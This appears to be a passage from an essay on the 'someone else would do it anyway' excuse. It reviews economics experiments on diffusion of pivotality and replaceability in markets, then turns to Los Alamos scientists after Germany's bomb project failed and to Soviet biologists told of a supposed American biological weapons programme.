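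The method grew out of *Morals and Markets* (2013), in which the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered people €10 to let a real laboratory mouse be killed. When people decided individually, 45.9% took the money, compared with 75.9% when they bargained in a market. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir found the same difference, but argued in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023) that repetition had caused it, since people in the market decided many times and the others only once. Later experimenters have had to rule out such differences in procedure before attributing their results to the excuse that someone else would do it anyway.

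### Eight people and eight mice

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019; journal version 2020), Falk, Neuber and Szech put some participants in groups where no single choice was likely to decide the outcome. The 252 participants in Bonn, mostly students, watched a video of mice dying in gas, and then each chose between €10 and nothing. For 124 of them, taking the money killed one mouse and refusing saved it. The other 128 were in groups of eight, each with eight mice, and if even one member took the €10, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time, and each could take the money whatever the others did.

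Participants in groups were more likely to take the money (58.6%) than those who decided alone (46.0%). The difference is modest, and the evidence for it is not very strong (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 25).

The mice died in all 16 groups. The researchers call this a striking effect, but most of it follows from the rule that the mice died if even one of the eight members took the money. Even if group members had taken the money no more often than people deciding alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than 1% of groups (0.54 to the power of eight). The share of people taking the money rose from 46.0% when deciding alone to 58.6% in groups, which is a better measure of the excuse's effect.

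Falk and colleagues explain the rise with a small model. Let c be the moral cost to a participant of the eight deaths, in units of €10, and let p be the chance that her choice is decisive, which is the chance that all seven others refuse. If she takes the money, she gains 1 and bears the cost c. If she refuses, she gains nothing and still bears c with probability 1 − p, because the mice may die anyway. She does at least as well by taking the money when

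1 − c ≥ −(1 − p) × c, which simplifies to c ≤ 1/p

A participant who is certain to be decisive takes the money only if preventing the mice's deaths is worth €10 or less to her. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that her choice is decisive, the limit rises to €20, and at 10% it rises to €100. So a participant who cares a good deal about mice may take the money because she thinks refusing would achieve little, even though her values haven't changed.

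From people's choices and their estimates of p, the researchers calculated that only 8.9% would have killed eight mice for €10 if deciding alone. That figure implies that the group setting had a far larger effect than the raw comparison suggests. But the calculation assumes that these estimates are unrelated to how much people care about the mice, which would be false if those who wanted the money convinced themselves that p was low.

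Some participants behaved as if p were irrelevant. Of those certain that refusing would save nothing, 17.9% refused anyway, much as Williams thought George might.

A second experiment, with 481 people, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or give the charity €15. The money was kept by 39.7% of those deciding alone and 58.3% of those in groups of eight, where one selfish choice destroyed the whole group's €120 donation. The researchers then announced a surprise second round. The share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups, where people had just learned that their donation was gone, but by less than one point among those deciding alone, so repetition alone can't explain the increase in the groups.

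In another version, 240 people took turns within their groups and knew what earlier members had done. In the first round, about 32% kept the money when the donation was still intact, but about 95% did so once someone had destroyed it. By then the excuse was true, because refusing could no longer help any child.

### A market in which anyone can take over

Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, tested the excuse in experimental markets. In the main experiment, 300 people at the University of Amsterdam, with an average age of about 21, traded in markets of five buyers and five sellers. Another 81 made repeated decisions alone, which guarded against the problem with the 2013 study. Each trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, for measles vaccine. The gains shrank with each unit traded. In the smallest market, a buyer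 and seller shared €3.80 on the first unit, then €2.40, €0.60, €0.40 and €0.20. On the last three units, the two traders together gained less than UNICEF lost.

The researchers varied how much each person could trade.

- In the single-unit market, everyone could trade one unit, and five trades were possible. A seller who stayed out reduced that to four.
- In the restricted market, everyone could trade three units, and 15 trades were possible. A seller who stayed out removed three of them.
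- In the unrestricted market, 15 trades were again possible, but anyone could make all of them. A seller who stayed out removed none, because the others could take over.

Participants made 75.5% of the possible trades in the single-unit market, 78.3% in the restricted market and 99% in the unrestricted one. Being able to trade more units had little effect on this share, but being replaceable increased it substantially. In the unrestricted market, 83% of participants tried to trade the units that earned a buyer and seller €0.20 between them. When the same people decided alone, only 9% were willing to cancel a donation for €0.20.

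A few unscrupulous traders could have done all this trading. To test that, Ziegler and colleagues restricted some markets to people whose concern for the donations was close to average, and told them so. These people made 99.8% of the possible trades. In the original unrestricted markets, 72% of the more scrupulous half had also tried to trade the least profitable units. Excluding the worst traders would therefore do little good if others can replace them. The researchers doubt, for instance, that dissolving Purdue Pharma, which marketed the painkiller OxyContin, will solve the American opioid crisis. They think limiting how much each trader can sell may work better.

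In 2023 the experimenters put another 200 people through unrestricted markets and changed their beliefs about how many others would trade. Just before the thirteenth unit, they told some traders about an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, and told others about a session in which nobody had. Traders told about the busy session expected 7.3 others to be active, compared with 3.6 among those told about the quiet one. On the side of the market that moved first, 70% of those told about the busy session tried to trade, compared with 44% of those told about the quiet one. This is the best evidence that believing oneself replaceable makes people more likely to trade, because the experimenters controlled which session each trader heard about.

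### Whether a social norm stops the excuse

Andrew Fastow, Enron's former chief financial officer, went to prison for hiding the company's losses. He later said that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". Someone can evidently believe he was replaceable and still think he did wrong.

Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir studied how much that second belief restrains people. They gave participants the chance to take a selfish action, with and without another participant who could take it instead. They tested both actions that a social norm condemns and actions on which no norm exists.

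Bartling and Özdemir have described the result less confidently over time. In a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling said that people are "insensitive to the replacement logic" if there is a clear norm that an action is inappropriate. The 2017 working paper, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, reported "a clear pattern" that people do not use the excuse where a norm condemns the act, but where no norm exists, they are more inclined to act selfishly if someone else could do so instead. In the summary of their 2023 journal article, Bartling and Özdemir say only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse's effect.

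The 2017 claim that a norm disables the excuse is much stronger than the 2023 finding that a norm may weaken it. Other researchers have not always noticed the change. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, cite the 2023 article for the stronger 2017 claim.

Their own results are hard to reconcile with that claim. After the trading, they described someone cancelling a €1.50 donation to earn €1 and asked participants how socially appropriate this was, paying them if they gave the most common answer in their session. On average, participants in every type of market rated it as "somewhat socially inappropriate" or worse. The ratings did not differ detectably between the restricted and unrestricted markets. People in the unrestricted market therefore knew the norm, but they still broke it by making almost every possible trade.

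The two teams may have studied norms of different strengths. "Somewhat inappropriate" expresses mild disapproval, and a norm against something worse might have held. It may also matter that the Amsterdam traders could repeatedly watch one another break the norm. An experiment would have to vary the strength of the norm within one market to tell these explanations apart.

### What people believed about each other

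Members of the mouse groups in the Bonn experiments greatly overestimated their own influence. If they were inventing the excuse, one would expect them to exaggerate how replaceable they were instead. About half thought there was more than a 10% chance that all seven others would refuse, but given how people actually chose, the chance was about 0.2%. With accurate beliefs, they would probably have killed more readily.

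Falk and colleagues also paid 87 people who had no stake in the outcome to estimate the same chance for the charity experiment. On average, their estimates did not differ significantly from those of the participants. This counts against widespread self-deception, though errors in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Participants gave their estimates just after choosing, and someone who had given up €10 might have wanted to believe that doing so could matter.

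In Amsterdam, participants correctly predicted that many others would trade. The measurements had a weakness, however. Participants' estimates of how many others would be active were unrelated to their estimates of how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. People who expected more activity traded more, but the second estimate showed no such link with trading.

Participants were less accurate about why the others traded. After both the restricted and unrestricted markets, they underestimated how much their fellow participants cared about the donations. One wrote, "Today, my faith in humanity has taken a giant blow." But most of the others had refused to cancel donations for small sums when deciding alone. If the participant who wrote this traded, they probably traded for the same reason. Ziegler and colleagues attribute such trading to a self-fulfilling expectation. If each trader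 expects the rest to trade regardless, even traders who care about the harm will join in.

That mistake could turn a no-difference argument into a worse-rival argument. A trader who sees her competitors selling can rightly conclude that they would replace her. If she also concludes that they have fewer scruples than she does, she is likely to be wrong, and they may think the same of her.

### Hearing the excuse when nothing else has changed

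Falk and colleagues' model shows that people who take the money when refusing would not change the outcome need not be deceiving themselves. An excuse that made people more willing to take the money without changing the facts would be better evidence of self-deception.

Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, reports an experiment in which he and Alexander Danzer asked people to choose between cheaper products with higher carbon emissions and more expensive, more sustainable ones. Choosing the cheap product earned the participant money, and choosing the sustainable one triggered a donation that reduced emissions. The sample matched the German population by age, gender, education and region. One group read that if they didn't buy the cheap product, someone else would, and another read that it would otherwise go to waste. A third group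 received the same background information without any excuse, and a control group received neither the information nor an excuse.

Both excuses led more people to choose the cheap product, and the one about waste had the larger effect. The background information alone had little effect. People who read an excuse also thought that selfish choices were more common and more acceptable. Yet the payoffs and donations were the same for everyone, so the excuses gave nobody a better reason to take the money. This is close to what Bandura meant by moral disengagement, although some participants may have taken the text as a hint about what the researchers expected. In a follow-up, correcting people's mistaken beliefs about others did not reliably remove the effect.

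Ziegler and colleagues mention a related 2016 experiment by Falk and Szech, in which almost a third of participants paid to make their own part in a morally questionable outcome less decisive. Someone concerned only with consequences would have no reason to pay for this.

In another of Holzmann's experiments, a first buyer could take up to two polluting products, and a second buyer could take whatever was left. First buyers could truthfully say that someone else might buy what they didn't, but they made little use of this excuse. Total purchases were higher than in a market with a single buyer, apparently because second buyers took the leftovers. First buyers seemed reluctant to take everything, and participants rated doing so as less acceptable when another buyer was waiting. First buyers' wish to leave something for the next person may have outweighed the excuse.

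Sharing the market also lowered support for a carbon price by about five percentage points when the revenue would go into the state budget. The drop was not significant when the revenue would go to participants or environmental projects. Lower support is awkward because a carbon price binds everyone, which makes it an obvious answer to the excuse that someone else will do it anyway.

The evidence overall is mixed. Ziegler and colleagues also mention a voting experiment by Katharina Brütt, Arthur Schram and Joep Sonnemans (2020), which gave no clear answer on whether people behave worse when their votes matter less. Abellan, in *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, designed a market with one, two or four buyers in turn, which could show whether the excuse grows stronger when there are more potential replacements.

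### What the experiments leave out

Most of the participants were students who earned about €20 for an hour or two, and the harms were small. The mice in Bonn were surplus animals that a laboratory would have killed without the experiment, as participants learned afterwards, so the experiment put no extra mice at risk and any refusal that affected the outcome saved one. A weapons scientist has years of salary at stake and may help to kill people. More money gives people more reason to look for an excuse, but graver harm may also make them less willing to accept one, so nobody can apply the percentages directly to weapons scientists.

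The more serious limitation for the worse-rival argument is that in nearly all these experiments the replacement does exactly the same harm. Falk and colleagues were aware that a replacement could be worse. They quote Boris Johnson, then British Foreign Secretary, who defended arms sales to Saudi Arabia in October 2016 by saying that other Western countries would step in with "nothing like the same compunctions". In a footnote they call this a refined version of "if I don't do it, someone else will" and suggest that it may often be an excuse rather than a sound justification. Their experiments can't show how often, because no group member could make the outcome better by taking the money.

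### An experiment on the worse-rival argument

An experimenter testing that argument would have to make the replacement worse than the participant. Suppose a participant can accept a job that cancels four vaccine donations. If she refuses, the job goes with a known probability r to someone who will cancel ten, and otherwise nobody does it. Refusing then leads to an average of 10 × r cancelled donations, so accepting does less harm only if r is above 40%.

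The experimenter would tell some participants that r is 30% and others that it is 70%. A third group would hear of a replacement who also cancels four, and a fourth would have no replacement. People who use the argument as a reason should accept much more often at 70% than at 30%. If mentioning a worse rival raises acceptance equally at both percentages, they are using it as an excuse. To distinguish greed from concern for the children, the experimenter should pay half of each group €10 only if they accept and the other half €10 whatever they choose.

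The job should also let people become as bad as the rival. Those who accept it could earn an extra euro for every further donation they cancel, up to ten. Someone who took the job to keep the number of cancelled donations at four, and then cancels nine, no longer has that justification.

Before deciding, some participants would learn only that the rival is "probably worse", and could open a free file showing his record. Half the files would show that he is no worse than the participant. The experimenter could count how many people opened the file and check whether those who found that the rival was no worse changed their minds.

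After several rounds, the experimenter would announce that the rival had left and that nobody would take over the job. Participants could then resign and keep what they had already earned. Some would stay for the money, so a comparison group would be offered the same job at the same pay, with no rival from the start. If the people who took the job because of the rival stay at a higher rate than the comparison group accepts, the argument has kept some of them in work they would otherwise have turned down.

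## Los Alamos after the German bomb project was known to have failed

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, designed the first atomic bombs at its Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Many people at the laboratory had gone there because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. As far as anyone knows, only one scientist then resigned because that reason no longer applied.

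### Why the fear was reasonable

The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, in Berlin in December 1938. The physicist Eugene Wigner feared that the discovery would lead Nazi Germany to build the first atomic bomb, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Princeton, Einstein, and the Bomb*. In July 1939 he and fellow Hungarian émigré Leo Szilard took their fears to Albert Einstein. In a letter he signed that August, Einstein told President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The German army did begin uranium research that year, and it could call on Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists in the world.

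Nobody outside Germany could tell how far this work had got. Preston (2017) describes how the Allies pieced together intelligence from many sources and wrongly concluded that the German government was trying to make a bomb. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Alex Wellerstein, who quotes the memo on his blog Nuclear Secrecy, points out that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany. Compton assumed that the Germans were as clever and well informed as his own colleagues. The assumption suited him because he wanted the American programme to go faster, but in the same memo he asked for more work on finding out what the Germans were doing.

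At about that time, German officials decided that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to succeed either. Arnold Kramish claimed in a 1986 book that a spy, Paul Rosbaud, who worked for a German scientific publisher, told the British about the decision to give up, but according to the conference talk *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects*, Kramish's evidence is thin.

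George would keep the zealous chemist out of a job by taking it himself, but the Allies could not keep Germany from building a bomb by building one themselves. Their argument for building it therefore had to rest on deterrence. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who started work on the bomb in Liverpool in 1939, recalled convincing himself that only the threat of retaliation could stop Germany from using such a weapon (quoted in Miller, 2005, *Leaving Manhatten Project*). He never meant the Allies to use theirs, "not even against the Germans". Deterrence might have failed against Hitler, who ordered the destruction of Germany's own infrastructure in March 1945, but a German monopoly on the bomb would have been worse.

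In *Thoughts on Making the Bomb*, Lamperti (2012) sees a strong case in hindsight that the Allies should never have built the bomb, but he can't see how anyone could have justified deciding against it in 1940 or 1941. He thinks the physicist Isidor Rabi came closest. Rabi turned down an offer from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, to be his associate director. Rabi disliked bombing, and his wife didn't want to move, but he also told Oppenheimer that the Allies could lose the war for lack of radar, which he was developing in Massachusetts. So even while the fear of a German bomb was justified, a scientist who wanted to defeat Hitler had other useful work to do.

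### What the Allies learned, and who heard it

General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, set up a group to collect intelligence on the German work in late 1943. The British had better sources, and by the end of the year they had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to trace for someone leading a secret bomb project, and they saw no sign of industrial work on the scale a bomb would require. Groves replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely, but that while doubts remained "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion".

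Other officials were already changing what they said. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

Groves had also created the Alsos Mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies into Europe and seized German laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon. Groves was not entirely convinced until the following spring, when the mission had captured the remaining German scientists and materials.

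Wellerstein writes on the Nuclear Secrecy blog that this uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since even a small chance of a German bomb could justify nearly anything. Groves did check his premise, but he demanded proof that little short of Germany's defeat could provide, so nothing he learned before then was likely to change what he did. He probably also had other reasons to continue. Lamperti recounts from Goudsmit's memoir that early in 1945 Goudsmit told an officer representing Groves that the Americans would not now have to use their bomb. The officer replied that "if we have such a weapon, we are going to use it".

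The scientists at Los Alamos learned of the German failure later and in less detail. The authorities did not share the Alsos findings with them, although Lamperti says that the conclusion became generally understood. Robert Wilson, who headed the laboratory's research division, said of the German failure in a 1982 interview, "We understood that at the end of the war" (Nuclear Museum, *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*). Politicians could be just as uninformed. According to Time, Goudsmit amazed a Senate hearing after the war when he described how far behind the Germans had been.

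Secrecy therefore excuses most of the scientists for not reconsidering in December 1944, but not after Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945. They exploded the first bomb ten weeks later, in the Trinity test of 16 July, and American crews dropped two more on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat kept his reasons for leaving to himself for forty years, until he wrote *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985). In the extract that the Nuclear Museum publishes as *Rotblat Account*, he describes a dinner in March 1944 at the Los Alamos home of James Chadwick, the head of the British team, where Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the war against Germany, and Rotblat felt that the project was betraying them. He also talked with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms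 race between East and West.

Rotblat had meanwhile concluded, without needing secret intelligence, that Germany was very unlikely to be close to finishing a bomb, because the Americans were taking so long even with all their money and factories. Towards the end of 1944 it became evident that Germany had abandoned its project. In his words, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to leave.

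Security officers had a thick dossier accusing Joseph Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He refuted it, but they still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving Los Alamos. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat's accounts differ in detail. In the Nuclear Museum's 1989 *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, he told the historian Martin Sherwin that Chadwick had brought him the news about Germany in October 1944. Sherwin was surprised, because the Alsos team had not yet made its discoveries, but Rotblat was sure of the date. Rotblat also told a writer in The New York Review of Books that this news had made up his mind, but the writer placed it after the Alsos discoveries. The British assessment of 1943 would explain how Chadwick could have known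 in October. Rotblat's versions of Groves's remark also vary on whether the Soviets were the whole purpose of the project or one purpose among others.

Rotblat's biographer, Brown (2025), writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than the 1985 account, "but no less noble". Rotblat did not know what had happened to his wife, who did not survive the war. He answered to Chadwick rather than to Oppenheimer, and he had a laboratory to return to in Liverpool because Chadwick thought having him back there would benefit British physics. Leaving was probably easier for him than for a young American. Although he had these other motives, he still stopped working on the bomb when he saw that his stated reason for building it no longer applied.

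His departure was unlikely to influence anyone else. Glover's spirals, in which each refusal makes the next one easier, can't begin if nobody hears about the first refusal. Decades later, Wilson still believed that no one had left.

### Why the others stayed

Rotblat wondered why colleagues who had also joined mainly because of Germany did not leave too. From conversations before he resigned and long afterwards, he gathered that the most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to see whether the calculations would prove correct, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were persuaded that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral scruples about the work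 and were content to let others decide how to use the bomb.

That is one man's impression, and someone who left may judge those who stayed too harshly. Still, of the reasons he reports, only the one about Japan could justify staying, while curiosity and ambition merely explain why people did.

Richard Feynman gave an explanation that wasn't on Rotblat's list in *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a transcript of his 1981 BBC interview. He had joined because he knew of no reason the Germans couldn't build a bomb if the Americans could. Then he worked very hard, along with everyone else. Looking back, he thought he had acted immorally in one respect, by losing sight of why he had joined. When Germany was defeated, it never occurred to him to reconsider, and he said of this, "I simply didn't think, okay?"

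Feynman was talking about Germany's surrender in May 1945, not the intelligence of 1944, so secrecy doesn't excuse him. His wife was dying of tuberculosis that spring, which might excuse him for thinking about little else, but he didn't offer that as an excuse or describe suppressing a pang of conscience. As Bandura said of routine, people absorbed in doing a task well can stop asking what it is for.

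Wilson's recollections are harder to reconcile. Word and Silence's *Week of the Bomb Wednesday* (2019) transcribes a statement he made for the documentary *The Day After Trinity*, in which he said he would like to think that he would have walked away when Germany fell, and could not understand why he hadn't. He said that leaving "simply was not in the air", and that he and his colleagues worked "as though we had been programmed to do that". In an article marking 25 years since the Trinity test, which Lamperti quotes, Wilson went further and wrote that re-examining his involvement never occurred to him, and that to his knowledge none of his friends raised the question.

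Yet in the Nuclear Museum interview he remembered organising a meeting on that question, probably between January and April 1945. He put up notices for a discussion of the "Impact of the Gadget", meaning the bomb. Oppenheimer warned him that he would get into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. About twenty people debated why they were still making a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won.

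Wilson may have forgotten the meeting when he wrote the article. He may also have had two different questions in mind, since people can discuss whether a project should continue without asking whether they themselves should leave it. The physicist Victor Weisskopf attended the meeting, and Word and Silence quotes him as saying later that "the thought of quitting did not even cross my mind".

### The case for finishing the bomb

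The war with Japan was the most immediate reason to continue. The battle for Okinawa, from April to June 1945, killed about 12,000 Americans and well over 100,000 Japanese soldiers and Okinawan civilians. American commanders were planning a November invasion of the Japanese home islands, and many civilians were dying in Japanese-occupied Asia. A scientist who thought the bomb would end the war in a few days had a serious reason to finish it, even without a German bomb project to compete against.

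But this is no longer a worse-rival argument. Rotblat told Makhijani that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb. They had set out to deter a country that might have the same weapon, but were now building a bomb to drop on a country that did not have one. Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's chief scientific adviser, had told the President in June 1943 that the emphasis of the programme would shift if they had Japan in mind, so the government had considered using the bomb against Japan well before the German threat faded, though most of the scientists had not. Wilson said he thought he was fighting the Nazis, "not the Japanese particularly". In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat recalled that many people changed their views about the bomb as they learned how cruelly Japan treated prisoners, which he attributed to the psychology of war.

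A reason adopted late can still be right. But Japan had been at war with the United States since December 1941, and few scientists gave it as their reason for building the bomb while they could still cite Germany. They also did little to check whether the new reason was sound. In June 1945 the physicists Oppenheimer, Compton, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence advised the government that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that they had known almost nothing about Japan's military situation and had believed an invasion was inevitable because they had been told so.

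The other reason for finishing the bomb was to shape the peace. Bohr said at Los Alamos in 1944 that he hoped a weapon this dangerous would force governments to cooperate in controlling it. At Wilson's meeting, Oppenheimer argued that the delegates about to found the United Nations in San Francisco should not do so without knowing about the bomb. The scientists distrusted the military and suspected that it would keep an untested bomb secret after the war. They agreed to finish and demonstrate the bomb so that the world could make peace knowing what such a weapon could do. Oppenheimer (1953), in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, recalled the impression that the bomb might bring not only the end of the war but "the end of such wars".

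This reason was not an afterthought, since Bohr held his view before the Alsos team reached Strasbourg and Wilson's colleagues debated theirs before Germany surrendered. It could also lead to the opposite conclusion, as the same talks with Bohr helped persuade Rotblat to leave. Its narrow form soon failed, because the delegates in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June, almost three weeks before the Trinity test. Nobody at Los Alamos seems to have stopped work on that account, and the broader hope that a known weapon was safer than a secret one survived. Wilson said of the meeting, "We came to the rationalization", though he may have meant only that they reached an answer by reasoning.

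The worse-rival argument could also be made anew with the Soviet Union in Germany's place. Groves had more or less made it at Chadwick's dinner table. Oppenheimer came near it in a November 1945 speech to his former colleagues, in which he recalled the feeling that atomic weapons had "a smaller chance of leading to disaster" if the United States developed them than if anyone else did. A Soviet rival did exist, but the American project helped it. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and Soviet scientists copied it for their first test in 1949.

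In the same speech, which the Nuclear Museum publishes, Oppenheimer said that he believed all the reasons people had given and had probably given them all himself. But he said the real reason they did the job was that it was "an organic necessity", because "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing." If he was right, the reasons may all have been good without affecting whether the scientists built the bomb.

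### Scientists who objected without leaving

Rotblat had shown that a scientist could stop working on the bomb, but others at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to change how it would be used. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck sent Stimson a report, written mainly by the chemist Eugene Rabinowitch. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and make international control harder to achieve. It proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island first. Oppenheimer's panel gave its contrary advice a few days later.

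Szilard, who served on Franck's committee, had done as much as anyone to start the bomb programme in 1939, but he now tried to restrain it. He drafted a petition to President Truman, and 70 scientists had signed the final version by 17 July. They wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, that Germany's defeat had removed this danger, and that they therefore felt bound to speak. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Groves held the petition until August, and Truman apparently never saw it.

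Wellerstein argues on Nuclear Secrecy that the project's purpose had changed from deterring a German bomb to using an American one first. Szilard had acted because he feared a German bomb, and when that fear went, he acted differently, which can look like a change of mind.

The Chicago scientists had finished most of their part of the work and had the advantage of time to think, while the people at Los Alamos were busier than ever. But by asking the government to change its conduct while keeping their own jobs, they showed that a scientist in 1945 could do something between resigning and carrying on as before. Wilson, who carried technical news between the two laboratories, had heard talk in Chicago of a demonstration and repeated it at Los Alamos.

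### Whether conduct changed

If scientists may build a dangerous weapon only while their reason for building it holds, those at Los Alamos needed a new justification after Germany's defeat, but they did not all have to leave. Someone who thought hard about Japan in May 1945 and decided to finish the bomb had reconsidered, even if he kept working without a break. So had someone who stayed to argue for a demonstration. Others could have slowed down, or told Oppenheimer that their further help depended on how the government meant to use the bomb. Wilson recalled that "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day." The people at his meeting wanted a demonstration, but they don't seem to have settled what they would do if the government refused one. Wilson felt betrayed when the government bombed Hiroshima without a demonstration.

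Comparing Rotblat with the whole staff would be unfair. If he was right that most of them had no scruples, they had never stayed at work because of Germany, and its defeat gave them nothing to reconsider. The test applies only to people who had joined because of Germany, and nobody counted them. Feynman and Wilson both said they had joined for that reason, and both later blamed themselves for not reconsidering. They were looking back after decades, and Wilson, at least, misremembered something. But neither had much to gain from the admission, and it is better evidence than a critic's guess about their motives. There is also no sign that they were insincere when they joined. They started because of a good argument, and continued because of the work itself after that argument no longer applied.

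## The Soviet biological weapons programme and its supposed American rival

The German bomb project was real, although it failed. The American biological weapons programme had already ended when Soviet biologists were working to compete with it in the 1970s and 1980s. Their superiors told them that the United States was secretly developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same. Very few of the biologists ever had a chance to check this claim.

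### A treaty without inspections

President Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons programme. Over the next few years, the country destroyed its stocks and converted the buildings to other uses. Britain proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, which the Soviet government opposed until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that American and Soviet negotiators then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspection from the British draft. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and neither could demand to inspect the other's laboratories.

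A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme. Milton Leitenberg dates the decision to the end of 1971, and Ken Alibek, the programme's best-known defector, to a secret decree of 1973. There were several decrees, which may explain the difference. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a new agency that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The whole programme involved 65,000 people, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of the 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas.

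The Soviet Union started its biological weapons programme in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one, so an American rival cannot explain why it began. But the United States did run a large programme from 1943 to 1969, and the claim Soviet scientists heard in the 1970s, that the Americans had such a programme, had therefore once been true.

### What recruits heard

In April 1975 a man in civilian clothes visited the medical institute in Tomsk, Siberia, where Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was training as a military doctor. Lecturers there had warned students about the enemy's biological weapons but never mentioned Soviet ones. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), the visitor offered him secret work that had "something to do with biological defense". Alibek assumed that this was not the whole truth, but he was 25 and too flattered to care.

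At his first posting, Alibek signed a pledge of silence, and then an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, spoke to each recruit alone. The officer told him that the Soviet Union had signed a treaty forbidding biological weapons. The United States had signed it too, the officer said, but "we believe that the Americans are lying." Alibek replied, sincerely, that he believed so too. The conversation took five minutes, and he says that no official ever raised an ethical question with him again.

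Alibek is the only witness to that conversation, but other scientists remembered similar ones. Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many of them for their history, which also draws on Central Committee papers and declassified Western documents, according to CISSM, the University of Maryland centre where Leitenberg worked. Zilinskas (2016) reports in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that all the interviewees from the secret laboratories had to attend KGB briefings with the same message. Some thought the briefings were slanted and a crude appeal to patriotism, so even insiders could doubt the claim.

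The officer's argument also didn't show how Soviet biological weapons would make the world safer. Like the Allied bomb during the war with Germany, they could do so only as a deterrent. But nobody is deterred by a weapon they don't know about, and the Soviet government denied having any biological weapons. A reviewer of the memoir in The New York Review of Books pointed out that it also had thousands of nuclear missiles to deter the United States. A secret stockpile might still have been useful for retaliation or a first strike, but neither use follows from the claim that the Americans were lying.

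### Why the claim was hard to check

The programme was more secret than the nuclear one because it was illegal. Zilinskas thinks only a few people even on the General Staff knew about it when the leadership decided to expand it. Scientists could discuss the supposed American programme only with colleagues who had attended the same briefings, and the state owned the newspapers they read.

Leaving was difficult too, and nobody in Alibek's group did. One of his friends from Tomsk lay on his bed drinking vodka and asked how doctors could do such work. After about four months Alibek tried to get out. He didn't dare confront the KGB, so he asked his father, a wounded war veteran, to write to the defence minister and ask for his son back. The minister replied warmly that the country couldn't spare him. Alibek felt trapped at first, but soon felt proud.

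An engineer called Markin did manage to leave. He retired to the collective farm where his mother lived, and the local KGB commander complained about having to watch him. Alibek later heard that Markin had got drunk, gone swimming and never come back. He asked whether Markin had been murdered and got no answer. The story comes from the memoir and doesn't establish a murder, but anyone in the programme who heard it would have hesitated to resign.

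In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four to former American weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained afterwards that the visit had been superficial. Soviet officials could also concede that the government laboratories had closed but say that the work had moved to universities and private companies. No visit could disprove that, because they could always suspect a university that had not been visited.

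### The American deception

American intelligence gave the Soviets some grounds for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they also used a double agent to tell the Soviets that a covert offensive programme was continuing. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish", and Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether the deceivers had been "a little too clever". The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

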